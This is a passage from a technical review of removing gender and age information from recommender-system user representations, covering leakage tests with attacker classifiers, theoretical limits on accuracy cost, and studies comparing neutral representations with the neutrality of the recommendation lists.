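| Nearest neighbours | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Support vector machine | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

This is much better evidence for distribution matching than two attackers could provide. It also shows that no single attacker is always the right choice. XGBoost had detected information left behind by the user-to-user loss when the neural network could not, but here it did no better than most of the others. According to the paper, adversarial training protects less well against classifiers unlike its own adversary. The gender results show little sign of this, since every attacker in the table scored between 0.54 and 0.56.

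The follow-up also replaced the first method's penalty on changes to the user representations, which was based on the assumption that small changes would have little effect on the recommendations. The researchers added random noise to the representations 300 times and compared the top ten lists before and after. The size of the change correlated only weakly with how similar the lists remained (−0.26). A new penalty, based on whether each user's top 20 items kept their order, correlated more strongly with that similarity (−0.77). Removal reduced NDCG by an average of 1.9% with the new penalty, compared with 4.9% with the old one.

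### Scores that hide a leak

When one group is much larger than the others, raw accuracy can hide a leak or make successful removal look like failure. After distribution matching for age, the neural network in the follow-up had a balanced accuracy of 0.333, exactly the chance level for three groups. Its F1 score, calculated in a way that makes it equal to plain accuracy, was 0.567 because the network put nearly everyone in the largest group, users under 35, who make up about 57% of the total. This result alone would be weak evidence of removal, since the neural network had also given nearly everyone the same label when the user-to-user loss was leaking gender. The evidence is stronger here because the tree-based attackers also scored close to 0.333.

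An attacker can also overfit to its training users. Ten per cent of the users in the smallest MovieLens dataset is 94 people. If each had a representation of 100 numbers, a linear classifier could almost always label all 94 correctly, even with randomly shuffled labels. On new users it might score about 0.5, even if a better-trained attacker would find a leak.

A more complex attacker is not always stronger. On the untreated representations, the neural network's balanced accuracy was 0.76 with two layers but 0.72 with four. The decision tree, a type of classifier that easily memorises its training data, reached only 0.63, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the leak even before removal.

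A final accuracy score also doesn't measure how easily the attacker reached it. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues measured this by training an attacker on a growing share of the data, starting with 0.1%, and testing it at each stage on the next block of labels. Each prediction adds −log₂ of the probability the attacker gave the correct label to a total, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.15 bits at 90%. This total, called the minimum description length, is low if the attacker can learn the attribute from a few examples.

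In their experiment on race in tweets, the method raised this total from 176 to 291, while the attacker's F1 score fell from 82% to 58%. The attribute became harder to learn but was still detectable. The measure helps compare two representations with the same final accuracy, because one may reveal the attribute to an attacker with a hundred labelled users and the other only to an attacker with ten thousand.

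### Known and new users

Researchers normally test attackers on users outside the attackers' training data, but the defence may still have been trained on those users. In both distribution-matching studies, calculating the loss required every user's gender, so the method had used each test user's own label to adjust that user's representation.

Suppose one number in the representation averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An attacker using it to guess gender would have an AUC of 0.76. The defence subtracts 0.5 from every woman's number and adds 0.5 to every man's, which lowers the AUC to 0.5. The defence cannot make this adjustment for new users who have not disclosed their gender, so the AUC among them is still 0.76.

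Gender could be predicted from Vassøy and colleagues' split autoencoder with an AUC of 0.65 for new users in the film data, compared with 0.50 for distribution matching, but the tests differ too much to show which method is better. A company needs a test on known users if it wants to protect its current members' data from theft, and a test on new users if it promises to ignore gender when recommending films to newcomers.

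Adjusting known users may also explain why the support vector machine scored 0.46 after distribution matching. Suppose the defence makes the average exactly 0 for both women and men across all users. If the 80% of women in the attacker's training data happen to average 0.1, the other 20% must average −0.4. An attacker that learns to associate high numbers with women will then misclassify most of the remaining users.

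Accuracy well below 50% still counts as a leak, because reversing the attacker's answers raises it above 50%. In one of Elazar and Goldberg's tests, an attacker guessed gender correctly 42.8% of the time, or 57.2% with its answers reversed.

### What a linear guarantee covers

Nobody can test every possible classifier, so some researchers try to prove that a whole class of them must fail. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) does this for linear classifiers, which multiply each number in a representation by a weight and add up the results. It proves that these classifiers can do no better than always making the same guess if and only if every group has the same average representation.

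LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the averages equal in a single calculation, with no adversary. For two groups, it replaces a representation *x* with

*x* − *d* × [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − μ)] / [*d*ᵀΣ⁻¹*d*]

where *d* is the women's average minus the men's, μ is the average over all users, and Σ records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The fraction measures how far a user lies towards the women's side, and the formula moves the user back by that amount. Among linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the representations least, measured by the average squared change.

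Suppose each user is represented by two uncorrelated numbers with equal spread. If *d* is (0.4, 0) and μ is (0.5, 0.1), a user at (0.9, 0.3) moves to (0.5, 0.3). Every user's first number becomes 0.5, and the second doesn't change. Finding *d* requires gender labels, but the calculation can then be applied to users who have not disclosed their gender.

Groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways. Suppose half of the women are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half of the men are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing, and logistic regression would give every user a 50% chance of being a woman. But multiplying each user's two numbers gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A neural network or a set of decision trees could learn this rule, and so could the decoder that calculates recommendations in a variational autoencoder.

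Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee applies only to the loss they minimise in training, such as cross-entropy, so a linear rule chosen in another way can still predict gender. In the example, the linear rule "woman if the two numbers add up to more than 1" labels 75% of users correctly.

The guarantee is also exact only for the users whose data LEACE used to calculate the averages. In a new group, the averages for women and men will differ slightly by chance, and by more if the new users' tastes differ from those of the original users.

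### A procedure for checking removal

Someone who wants to know whether a recommender still encodes gender could avoid most of these mistakes as follows. The numbers are for MovieLens-1M.

1. Divide the users before training anything. Use 60% to train the recommender and the removal method, 20% to train attackers and 20% for the final test. Keep the genders of the last two groups away from the removal method, including when choosing its settings. If the method cannot handle new users, test it on known ones and state this with the result.
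2. Freeze the recommender and ignore the adversary's score. Calculate the representations of the attackers' users and the test users exactly as the live system would.
3. Rescale each number to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a collapsed representation cannot defeat an attacker merely because its numbers are so close together. Then train several kinds of attacker, including logistic regression, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, a neural network and boosted trees. Tune them and choose the strongest without using the test users.
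4. Run the same attackers on the untreated representations. If they cannot find gender there, their failure on the cleaned ones means little. Train them on a quarter, a half and all of their users as well. If the scores are still rising at the end, an attacker with more data would probably find more.
5. Report AUC, balanced accuracy, and the shares of women and men identified correctly. Investigate any attacker that gives everyone the same label or scores well below 0.5.
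6. Find out what chance looks like by shuffling the attackers' training labels, retraining and repeating this many times. Paul and colleagues use shuffled labels as their baseline. With about 342 women and 866 men in the test, balanced accuracy would typically fall between 0.47 and 0.53 even if the representations contained nothing about gender.
7. Repeat the whole process with different random splits and training runs, because adversarial training can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Measure NDCG on the same frozen models, so that the privacy result and the accuracy result describe the same system.

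If the strongest attacker scores 0.51, the leak is too small for these attackers to detect with about 1,200 labelled users. An attacker with a million labelled users might still detect it.

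## What theory says about the limits and cost of removal

Attackers can show that a user representation still contains information about gender, but not how accurate a recommender could be without that information. Mathematical limits apply to every possible removal method. Most of the known limits concern yes/no predictions, such as whether a user will click on an item, and apply only partly to ranked lists.

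### Measuring information in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a coin that lands heads with probability *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing when you learn another. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it. If you don't know which coin it is, heads and tails are equally likely, so your uncertainty about the result (its entropy) is 1 bit. If you do know, 0.97 bits remain. The mutual information is the difference, 0.03 bits. Seeing the result also tells you 0.03 bits about which coin it was, because mutual information is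 the same in both directions. It is zero only when the two things are independent.

The coins can stand for women and men in equal numbers, and heads for a click on a particular item. If women click 60% of the time and men 40%, knowing a user's gender removes 0.03 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether that user clicks.

### Does a useful recommender have to reveal gender?

Resheff and colleagues, who introduced adversarial training to recommenders, also proved two theorems about what such systems must reveal. Let *v* be the outcome, *v̂* the prediction and *d* the attribute. *I* stands for mutual information, and *H*[*v*|*d*] for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the attribute is known. According to their first theorem,

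if *I*(*v*; *v̂*) > *H*[*v*|*d*], then *I*(*v̂*; *d*) > 0

So a prediction must carry some information about gender if it carries more information about the click than the uncertainty that remains about the click once the user's gender is known.

To prove this, suppose the prediction carries no information about gender. Gender and the prediction are then separate clues to the click, and together they provide at least as much information as the two amounts added up. That sum cannot exceed *H*[*v*], the total uncertainty about the click. Gender already supplies *H*[*v*] − *H*[*v*|*d*], which leaves at most *H*[*v*|*d*] for the prediction. A prediction that supplies more must therefore overlap with gender. (The published proof treats the joint information as exactly equal to the sum. It can be larger, but the conclusion still holds.)

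In the click example, *H*[*v*|*d*] is 0.97 bits out of a possible 1. For the theorem to apply, a yes/no predictor that made as many mistakes on clicks as on non-clicks would have to be right 99.7% of the time. Real recommenders are far less accurate. Before any removal, Resheff and colleagues' system placed the hidden film among its top ten for about 3% of users.

They nevertheless conclude that information will leak for "any meaningful recommendation system and user characteristic". The theorem doesn't support this. If a characteristic is unrelated to taste, the threshold *H*[*v*|*d*] equals *H*[*v*], and no prediction can exceed it. If the characteristic affects taste, a recommender below the threshold may or may not reveal the characteristic.

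### From the representation to the prediction

The other theorem compares the prediction with the user representation *p*, treating the item representations as fixed:

*I*(*p*; *d*) ≥ *I*(*v̂*; *d*)

The representation contains at least as much information about gender as any prediction calculated from it. This follows from the data processing inequality, the rule that a calculation cannot add information about something outside the data. Anyone who has the representation can calculate the prediction, so learning the representation amounts to learning the prediction first and the remaining details afterwards. The chain rule, which *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains in similar terms, adds up the information gained at each step. The second step adds zero or more, so the total is at least the information in the prediction.

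The inequality works in only one direction. Gender can be fully recoverable from a representation even when the predictions contain no information about it, as in the earlier example, where the +1 and −1 never affected the lists.

Mutual information also counts all the information present, however hard it is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains as much information as the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. The paper defines usable information as how much a particular family of models can improve its predictions by using the data, and shows that processing the data can increase it.

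A recommender could do the same. In the earlier example, where only the product of two numbers separated women from men, logistic regression could not predict gender from the representation. If the decoder uses that product to score a film, logistic regression can identify everyone's gender from the score. A Recommendation AUC above the Representation AUC would therefore not contradict the theorem, because the attacker on the representation could have been too weak.

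### A lower limit on errors

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a more useful limit. It depends on base rates, the share of each group with a positive outcome, which here is a click. If yes/no predictions are independent of gender, then

women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ the difference between their base rates

If 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men click, independence requires the system to predict the same number of clicks for both groups. If it predicts 50 for each, it misses at least 10 women who click and wrongly predicts clicks for at least 10 men. If it predicts 60, it can be right about every woman but must be wrong about at least 20 men. If it predicts 40, it can be right about every man but misses at least 20 women who click. Whatever number it predicts, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20%, the difference between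 their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more.

In this example, any predictor that is right more than 90% of the time must therefore reveal something about gender. The next table compares this threshold with the one from Resheff and colleagues' theorem, again assuming groups of equal size and as many mistakes on clicks as on non-clicks.

| Click rates of the two groups | Must reveal gender above this accuracy (Resheff and colleagues) | Must reveal gender above this accuracy (Zhao and Gordon) |
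|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 99.7% | 90% |
| 75% and 25% | 97% | 75% |
| 90% and 10% | 88% | 60% |

Zhao and Gordon point out that when one group is larger, the overall error can stay small while the minority's is large. If 72% of users are men, as in MovieLens-1M, a system that predicts 40% of each group will click could be right about every man and wrong about 20% of women. Its overall error would be under 6%, lower than if it were wrong about 10% of each group.

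The limit is lower when removal is incomplete. Zhao and Gordon subtract from it the total variation distance between the two groups' representations, which is the largest difference in how often any event occurs in them. This distance equals twice the balanced accuracy of the best possible attacker, minus one. If an attacker reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.6, the distance is therefore at least 0.2, which reduces the limit in the click example to zero. Many of the cleaned recommenders described earlier left attackers at between 0.55 and 0.64, so in theory they needed to lose little or no accuracy on an outcome like this one.

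The limit also applies to the total error, not to the increase caused by removal, so a system that already makes many mistakes may be able to satisfy it without making more. Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on 1994 US census data, predicting who earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact parity the error rates for men and women must add up to at least 19.7%. The ordinary network's error rates already added up to 27.5%.

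| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Difference in predicted rates | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points | 11.5 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points | 10.6 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points | 10.6 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points | 11.2 points |

Raising the weight to 5 removed five sixths of the difference in predicted rates and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising it further to 50 removed almost nothing more but added another 3.5 points. The limit cannot explain the second increase, which probably came from the adversary disrupting the training.

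In the census data, the difference in error rates between the groups, the equivalent of a quality gap, hardly changed. Zhao and Gordon prove that a neutral representation gives the groups similar error rates if the outcomes contain little noise and roughly the same decision rule suits both groups. They think neither condition fully held in this data.

### Ratings and ranked lists

Many recommenders predict numerical ratings, and *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) extends the limit to such predictions. If women give a film 3.9 stars on average and men give it 3.5, and the predicted ratings are independent of gender, the average errors for the two groups add up to at least 0.4 stars. The full bound uses the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' rating distributions, so it can be above zero even when the averages are equal.

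The same reasoning applies to a list with a single place. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men want item A, and everyone else wants item B. If the system shows each user one item, independently of gender, the percentage of women who don't get what they want plus the percentage of men who don't is at least 20%. In a larger catalogue, differences of only two percentage points per item can add up to the same minimum. If ten films are each the favourite of 6% of women and 4% of men, and ten others are each the favourite of 4% of women and 6% of men, the total is again at least 20%.

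The limit in the example with A and B disappears if the list has room for two items, because the system can show everyone both. It still has to put one of them first. If the wanted item comes second for 10% of users, the average NDCG is 0.96 instead of 1. Neutrality would therefore reduce NDCG by about 4% here for a system with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes. The calculation doesn't give the size of the loss for systems that know much less.

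Applying the yes/no limit to each film separately gives a weak constraint. If 12% of women and 10% of men want a film, the limit requires an average error of only 1%, far below the 11% error of a system that never recommends the film.

Zhao's limit on ratings doesn't automatically apply to lists either. *Fairness-aware Personalized Ranking Recommendation via Adversarial Learning* (2021) notes, for groups of items, that scores are only an intermediate step and that similar scores need not lead to similar rankings. The same is true for groups of users. Suppose film A scores 2 or 4 and film B scores 1 or 3, with each score occurring half the time for both women and men. If women's scores for (A, B) are either (2, 1) or (4, 3), A always ranks first. If men's are either (2, 3) or (4, 1), A ranks first only half the time.

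### When removal need not cost accuracy

When both groups have the same base rates, the limit is zero and nothing in it prevents a neutral system from being perfectly accurate. *Beyond Parity* (2017) argues that parity suits collaborative filtering only if preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute. Since tastes do vary with gender, race and age, it warns that enforcing parity may seriously damage recommendations. (Whether such differences ought to be removed is a separate question.)

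But removal can be free even where tastes differ. Suppose half the women and half the men on a site are horror fans, and the site has to predict who will click on a horror film:

| | Women's chance of clicking | Men's chance of clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Horror fans | 80% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 40% | 20% |
| Whole group | 60% | 40% |

The best yes/no prediction is "click" for fans and "no click" for everyone else, whatever their gender. It is right 70% of the time in both groups. A representation that recorded only whether someone was a fan would be perfectly neutral and would allow equally accurate yes/no predictions. Including gender would still make the estimated probabilities more accurate, which might matter when the site ranks this film against others.

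This is possible because people's behaviour is noisy, which Zhao and Gordon's limit does not take into account. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, derive the exact minimum error under parity with this noise included, for classifiers that may use the protected attribute and make random choices. Finding that minimum means solving a Wasserstein barycentre problem, which involves finding the distribution that all groups can be moved to with the least total change. RAID uses the same kind of central distribution to bring groups together.

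*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that perfectly removing an attribute from a representation loses at least the mutual information between the two, whatever the representation is used for. Suppose there are eight equally common representations, four belonging to women and four to men. Identifying a user's representation takes 3 bits. If a system pairs each of the women's representations with one of the men's and gives both the same code, four codes remain. Identifying a user's code takes 2 bits, so the system has lost the 1 bit that specified gender.

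In MovieLens-1M, the entropy of gender is 0.86 bits, while identifying one of the 6,040 users takes 12.6 bits. In the best case, then, removing gender destroys only a small part of what a representation can hold, but according to the paper, not all data allow the best case. Accuracy also depends on which representations the system merges. Merging the representations of a woman and a man who both love horror reduces accuracy much less than merging hers with that of a man who hates it.

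The abstract of *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) seems to contradict this, stating that features without group information also lose all predictive signal. But the theorem requires more than having the same distribution of representations for women and men overall. The distributions must also match among users who click and among users who don't.

Meeting both conditions does remove everything useful. Suppose horror fans make up a share *a* of the people who click and a share *b* of those who don't, and these shares are the same for women and men. If 60% of women and 40% of men click, fans make up 0.6*a* + 0.4*b* of women and 0.4*a* + 0.6*b* of men. Neutrality requires these to be equal, which happens only if *a* equals *b*, and then knowing that someone is a fan doesn't help predict whether they click. The horror example keeps useful information because it meets only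 the neutrality condition. Fans are 67% of the women who click and 75% of the men who do.

Matsui Smola and Smola also derive a limit on how much predictive signal can survive when the conditions hold only approximately. They compare three kinds of removal method with that limit on income and criminal justice data. Most of the results are well below it, so the methods lose more signal than the theory requires, which suggests that better ones could lose less.

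### When removing an attribute can help

All these limits concern accuracy measured against recorded outcomes, which may be the wrong goal if the records are biased. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) examines when removal can and cannot improve accuracy.

One analysis divides a model's input into features that come from the condition it has to predict and features that come from the protected attribute. In a photograph used to diagnose a skin lesion, the lesion belongs to the condition and the colour of the surrounding skin belongs to the attribute. Under its definition, the data are unbiased if skin colour doesn't help to predict the diagnosis once the lesion is known.

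They then require removal to be both effective and harmless. It is effective if it takes out protected information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if it loses nothing that helps predict outcomes in the test data. If the training data are unbiased, a well-trained ordinary model does not encode skin colour, so there is nothing to remove. If they are biased, skin colour helps predict the diagnosis, so removing it reduces accuracy on test data with the same bias. Removal can therefore meet both requirements only if the test data differ from the training data.

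On the job site, women seldom applied for engineering jobs because they seldom saw them. Removing gender would make a model look worse when tested on those past applications, but the model might do better once the site shows the jobs to everyone.

The argument assumes that ordinary models ignore irrelevant features. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model with too little data may fail to ignore them, and that removal might then help by keeping the model simpler. That could explain why recommenders occasionally became slightly more accurate after adversarial training, though chance could also explain it. Their division of the input is also hard to apply to viewing histories, because the same film is evidence of both taste and gender.

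Jones and colleagues tested their argument in 660 training runs on five sets of medical images, including chest X-rays and photographs of skin and eyes. They compared ordinary training with adversarial removal of sex, age, race or skin type. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it, for both groups and in every combination of dataset and attribute.

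They then added bias to the training data of one group and tested on unaltered images. In one version they blurred half of that group's images of disease, in another they deleted half, and in a third they labelled half as healthy. Removal clearly helped the disadvantaged group only with the blurred images, and only where the attribute was easy to predict. Where it was hard to predict, removal made accuracy substantially worse for both groups. The researchers suggest that in that case the features that reveal the attribute are more entangled with those that reveal the disease.

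Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, list AUCs for predicting the attribute that range from 0.64 for sex in eye photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. In a related experiment, they mislabelled a quarter of one group's diseased patients as healthy and trained ordinary models on the data. Accuracy fell significantly only where the AUC for the attribute was above 0.9. Where the groups were harder to tell apart, the models applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled group to both groups.

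Classifiers predicted gender from user representations in Vassøy and colleagues' ordinary music and film recommenders with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.80, which is in the lower half of the range for medical images. If the pattern found in medical images also held for these recommenders, removing gender would be more likely to reduce accuracy than to improve it. But a film recommender differs from an X-ray classifier in many ways, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on recommenders.

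Jones and colleagues had to create the bias themselves because researchers rarely know what biases real data contain, and anyone who had an unbiased dataset could simply train on it. Most recommender studies test on the same kind of past behaviour that they train on, so they can measure the accuracy lost by removing gender but are unlikely to detect a benefit. Detecting a benefit on a job site would require applications collected while the site showed women and men the same vacancies.

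## Whether neutral representations produce neutral recommendations

Most tests of attribute removal examine only the user representation, but what users see is the recommendations. Resheff and colleagues wrote in 2018 that an attacker could start from either one, but they measured only what the representation revealed, and much of the later research did the same. Researchers usually assume that if a classifier is less able to distinguish women's representations from men's, women and men will also receive more similar recommendations.

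In their March 2026 paper, Vassøy and colleagues tested the assumption that neutral representations produce neutral recommendations and found it only partly right. Training a recommender to hide age and gender in its representations made recommendation lists more alike across age and gender groups. But Representation AUC was a poor guide to how much the lists still differed, so it was a poor way to choose between models.

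### How the comparison worked

The researchers compared an ordinary variational autoencoder with three versions that hide age and gender. They designed two of these, VAERel and VAE2Adv, which edit a user's history before the autoencoder processes it. The third, VAEAfrl*, adapts a method by Xinyu Zhu, Lilin Zhang and Ning Yang that trains a filter on the latent vector against adversaries. The researchers varied how strongly each model hid the attribute, which produced a range of Representation AUCs, and examined the recommendation lists at each level.

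The researchers used MovieLens-1M, divided users into two genders and two age groups, and tested only on people absent from the training data. Each person received 40 recommendations. The researchers had expected lists of ten to show too little demographic influence to measure. List length mattered less than they expected, but they kept 40 because the results varied less.

The study also used artificial data, which made it possible to change one property at a time. The standard version had 4,000 items and 4,000 users, 30% of them in the smaller group. A setting called ε controls how much the groups' tastes overlap, from 0 (they like entirely different items) to 1 (they have the same tastes). The generator gives each item a popularity score and each user a set of preferences, then draws the items that would appeal to each user and samples the user's history from those. The main comparison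 used 50 datasets for each of 50 values of ε.

Four simple baselines helped to show how the measures behave:

- The popularity baseline recommends the most popular items that the user has not already chosen.
- The random baseline picks items at random, again leaving out those already chosen.
- The group-popularity baseline recommends whatever is most popular within the user's own demographic group.
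- Max Division recommends the most divisive items to whichever group prefers them.

The last two are deliberately discriminatory, so a useful measure should give them bad scores.

### Four measures of difference between lists

An invented example shows how three of the measures work. Five women and ten men each receive a list of three films, in this order:

| List | Women who receive it | Men who receive it |
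|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 2 |
| B, C, D | 1 | 2 |
| C, D, E | 1 | 6 |

**Demographic Ratio AUC** uses the share of each film's past viewers who belong to the smaller group, here women. Suppose these shares are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B, 0.35 for C, 0.25 for D and 0.15 for E. Each user's score is the median share in their list, which is 0.45, 0.35 or 0.25 for the three lists. Of the 50 pairs of a woman and a man, the woman scores higher in 30 and the two tie in 14. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 37/50, or 0.74.

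**Item ratio** compares how often the system recommends each film to women and to men. Women make up a third of the users, so if gender made no difference, about a third of each film's recommendations would go to women.

| Film | Recommendations to women | Recommendations to men | Women's share | Distance from one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
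| C | 5 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| E | 1 | 6 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The item ratio is the average distance, 0.15, and 0 would be ideal. (The paper's definition refers to counts in the training data, but its later discussion of the measure is about counts of recommendations.)

**Extended Kendall-Tau** compares one combined list per group. Ranking the films by how many people in each group receive them gives a top three of C, B, A for women and C, D, E for men. The standard Kendall's tau counts how many pairs of items stand in the same order in two lists, but it requires both lists to contain the same items. Van der Geer, in *Using Kendall's tau to compare recommendations*, describes an extension that puts the missing items in a shared last place and adds dummy items until each list is twice its original length. The formula is

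τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / √[(*n*₀ − *n*ₐ)(*n*₀ − *n*_b)]

where *n*₀ is the number of pairs, and *n*ₐ and *n*_b are the numbers of tied pairs in each list.

In the example, each extended list has six entries (the five films and one dummy), which make 15 pairs. Three pairs are tied in each list. Five pairs, all involving C, are in the same order in both lists, and four are in opposite orders, so τ is (5 − 4)/12, or 0.08. The lowest possible value for lists of three is −0.75, and rescaling so that this becomes −1 gives a final score of −0.05.

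Identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score −1. The measure gives more weight to the top of the list. Under van der Geer's formula, replacing the last item in a list of five gives a score of 0.80, while replacing the first gives 0.27. Reversing the list gives 0.33, because the items are the same.

**Neural AUC** requires a trained classifier. The researchers first trained a network to take one item a user liked and predict the others. This gave every item a vector that reflects general patterns of taste. They then trained the classifier, a second network, to predict a user's group from the ordered list of these vectors and each item's demographic ratio. The vectors make it harder for the classifier to memorise rare items, which might appear in only a few lists and seem linked to gender by chance.

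### The lists became more alike

Hiding an attribute in the representation affects what people are recommended. VAERel's lists differed less between the groups than the ordinary autoencoder's on every measure, except where the groups' tastes were already almost the same. This remained true when the researchers changed the size of the smaller group.

On MovieLens, Recommendation AUC fell towards 0.5 while Representation AUC was still about 0.6, for both gender and age. A company that wants women and men to receive similar films might therefore not need a perfectly neutral representation. Vassøy and colleagues conclude that once Recommendation AUC reaches 0.5, further removal is likely to make the recommendations less accurate without making them any more equal. This applies only if the goal is similar recommendations. A company worried about someone stealing its user representations would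 still be at risk, because the thief could predict users' gender and age from them better than chance.

Representation AUC also had no fixed relationship with how much the recommendation lists revealed about users. For the ordinary autoencoder on artificial data, Demographic Ratio AUC fell almost linearly with Representation AUC as the groups' tastes converged. But VAERel had a lower Recommendation AUC than the ordinary model over much of the range where their Representation AUCs were equal, even though its user groups differed more in taste. The ordinary model reached those Representation AUCs only on data where the groups had more similar tastes.

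The methods that hide attributes also differed in how their Representation AUC related to their Recommendation AUC. On MovieLens, VAE2Adv and VAEAfrl* had different Recommendation AUCs at the same Representation AUC. On artificial data with largely shared tastes (ε = 0.74), VAERel and VAEAfrl* had similar Recommendation AUCs, although VAERel's Representation AUC was about 0.04 higher. Someone choosing by Representation AUC would have preferred VAEAfrl*, but the lists would have been no more similar. The pattern was the opposite on MovieLens, so a developer cannot measure how the two AUCs relate on one dataset and apply the result to another.

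The researchers' 2023 tests of the split autoencoder had already hinted at this. Besides Representation AUC, Vassøy and colleagues measured the similarity of the groups' top 100 films with Kendall-Tau and a χ² statistic, which is higher when the groups receive films at more different rates. These are the results on MovieLens-1M:

| Model | Gender: Representation AUC | Gender: χ² | Gender: Kendall-Tau | Age: Representation AUC | Age: χ² | Age: Kendall-Tau |
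|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.804 | 2,990 | 0.56 | 0.859 | 2,636 | 0.54 |
| Adversary | 0.678 | 1,121 | 0.82 | 0.675 | 905 | 0.79 |
| Split, shuffling | 0.687 | 1,054 | 0.85 | 0.695 | 853 | 0.84 |
| Split, correlations | 0.652 | 1,355 | 0.80 | 0.629 | 1,151 | 0.77 |

All three methods made the lists much more alike. Among the three, however, the more neutral the representation was, the more the lists differed. The split model with the correlation penalty differs from the other two in χ² by only about as much as the results vary between runs, so this doesn't prove that it was worse. But the table doesn't support choosing it for having the lowest Representation AUC.

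Measuring the lists also works for recommenders that have no user representation. The 2023 tests included SLIM, an older method that stores only relationships between items, so it has no Representation AUC. Its χ² for gender was 2,285, lower than the ordinary autoencoder's, but its Kendall-Tau was also lower, at 0.48. SLIM's lists were therefore more equal than the autoencoder's by χ² but less equal by Kendall-Tau.

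### Information that never reaches the list

A representation can reveal gender without affecting the recommendations if the decoder doesn't use the part that encodes gender, such as the number in the earlier job site example that was +1 for women and −1 for men. Even if the decoder uses that part, the list may stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Suppose a recommender gives three films scores of 2.1, 1.8 and 1.2 for a man, and 2.11, 1.8 and 1.2 for a woman with the same tastes. Anyone who can see the scores can tell the two people apart, but the top film leads by at least 0.3 for both, so they get the same films in the same order. Vassøy and colleagues point out that a representation could encode gender in its least significant digits, and a classifier could then detect it perfectly while the recommendations stayed identical.

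Shortening the recommendation list hides more of gender's effect. If gender affects only which films appear in places 41 to 100, a list of 40 shows no sign of it. The researchers' measurement then misses the difference, though a user who scrolls further would eventually see it.

Conversely, a tiny change in the representation can swap the order of two films with nearly equal scores, such as 1.500 and 1.501. A small amount of remaining information could therefore affect many users' lists if their top films have nearly equal scores, and almost none if the scores are far apart. This is one reason the same Representation AUC can go with different recommendations.

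### Is Representation AUC an upper limit?

Vassøy and colleagues write that Representation AUC will "always be an upper bound" of Recommendation AUC. This is true for the best possible classifiers if the system calculates its lists from the representation alone, because calculating a list cannot add information about gender (the data processing inequality).

A low Representation AUC doesn't guarantee that the best possible AUC is also low. The researchers used logistic regression for the representations, which would miss a pattern that depends on the product of two numbers, like the earlier one, even if the decoder made it visible in the lists. They also trained the logistic regression on test users only, while the list classifiers learned from the larger training set, although they found no significant difference in average results between these two ways of training.

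The more serious exception is that most recommenders also use the user's history to leave out items the user has already chosen. Gender can still affect the list through that history, even when the representation contains no information about it.

The popularity baseline has only this second route. It in effect represents every user identically, so its Representation AUC could only be 0.5. Suppose 60% of women and 20% of men have seen a popular romance. The baseline recommends it to everyone who has not seen it, 40% of women and 80% of men. Guessing "man" for everyone whose list includes the romance and "woman" for everyone else would be right for 80% of men and 60% of women, a balanced accuracy of 0.70. This one film therefore reveals a good deal about users' gender, even though the recommender applies the same rule to everyone.

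This pattern appeared in the artificial data. When tastes partly overlapped, the popularity baseline's Demographic Ratio AUC fell below 0.5. That measure takes women's favourites in a list as a sign that the user is a woman, but the users who could still be recommended those favourites were more often men. Neural AUC was above 0.5 on the same data because the network could learn the reversed relationship. When the groups' tastes barely overlapped, both measures were high, which the researchers attribute to the larger group's favourites making up most of the popular items.

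Even the random baseline's lists revealed a little about the groups when their tastes overlapped least, because the baseline also excludes items each user has already chosen. The effect was much smaller because these items are only a small part of the catalogue the baseline draws from.

The two baselines also received very different verdicts from the measures, although neither uses demographic information:

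| Baseline | Recommendation AUC | Item ratio | Kendall-Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Often far from 0.5 | Best of all models | Best of all models |
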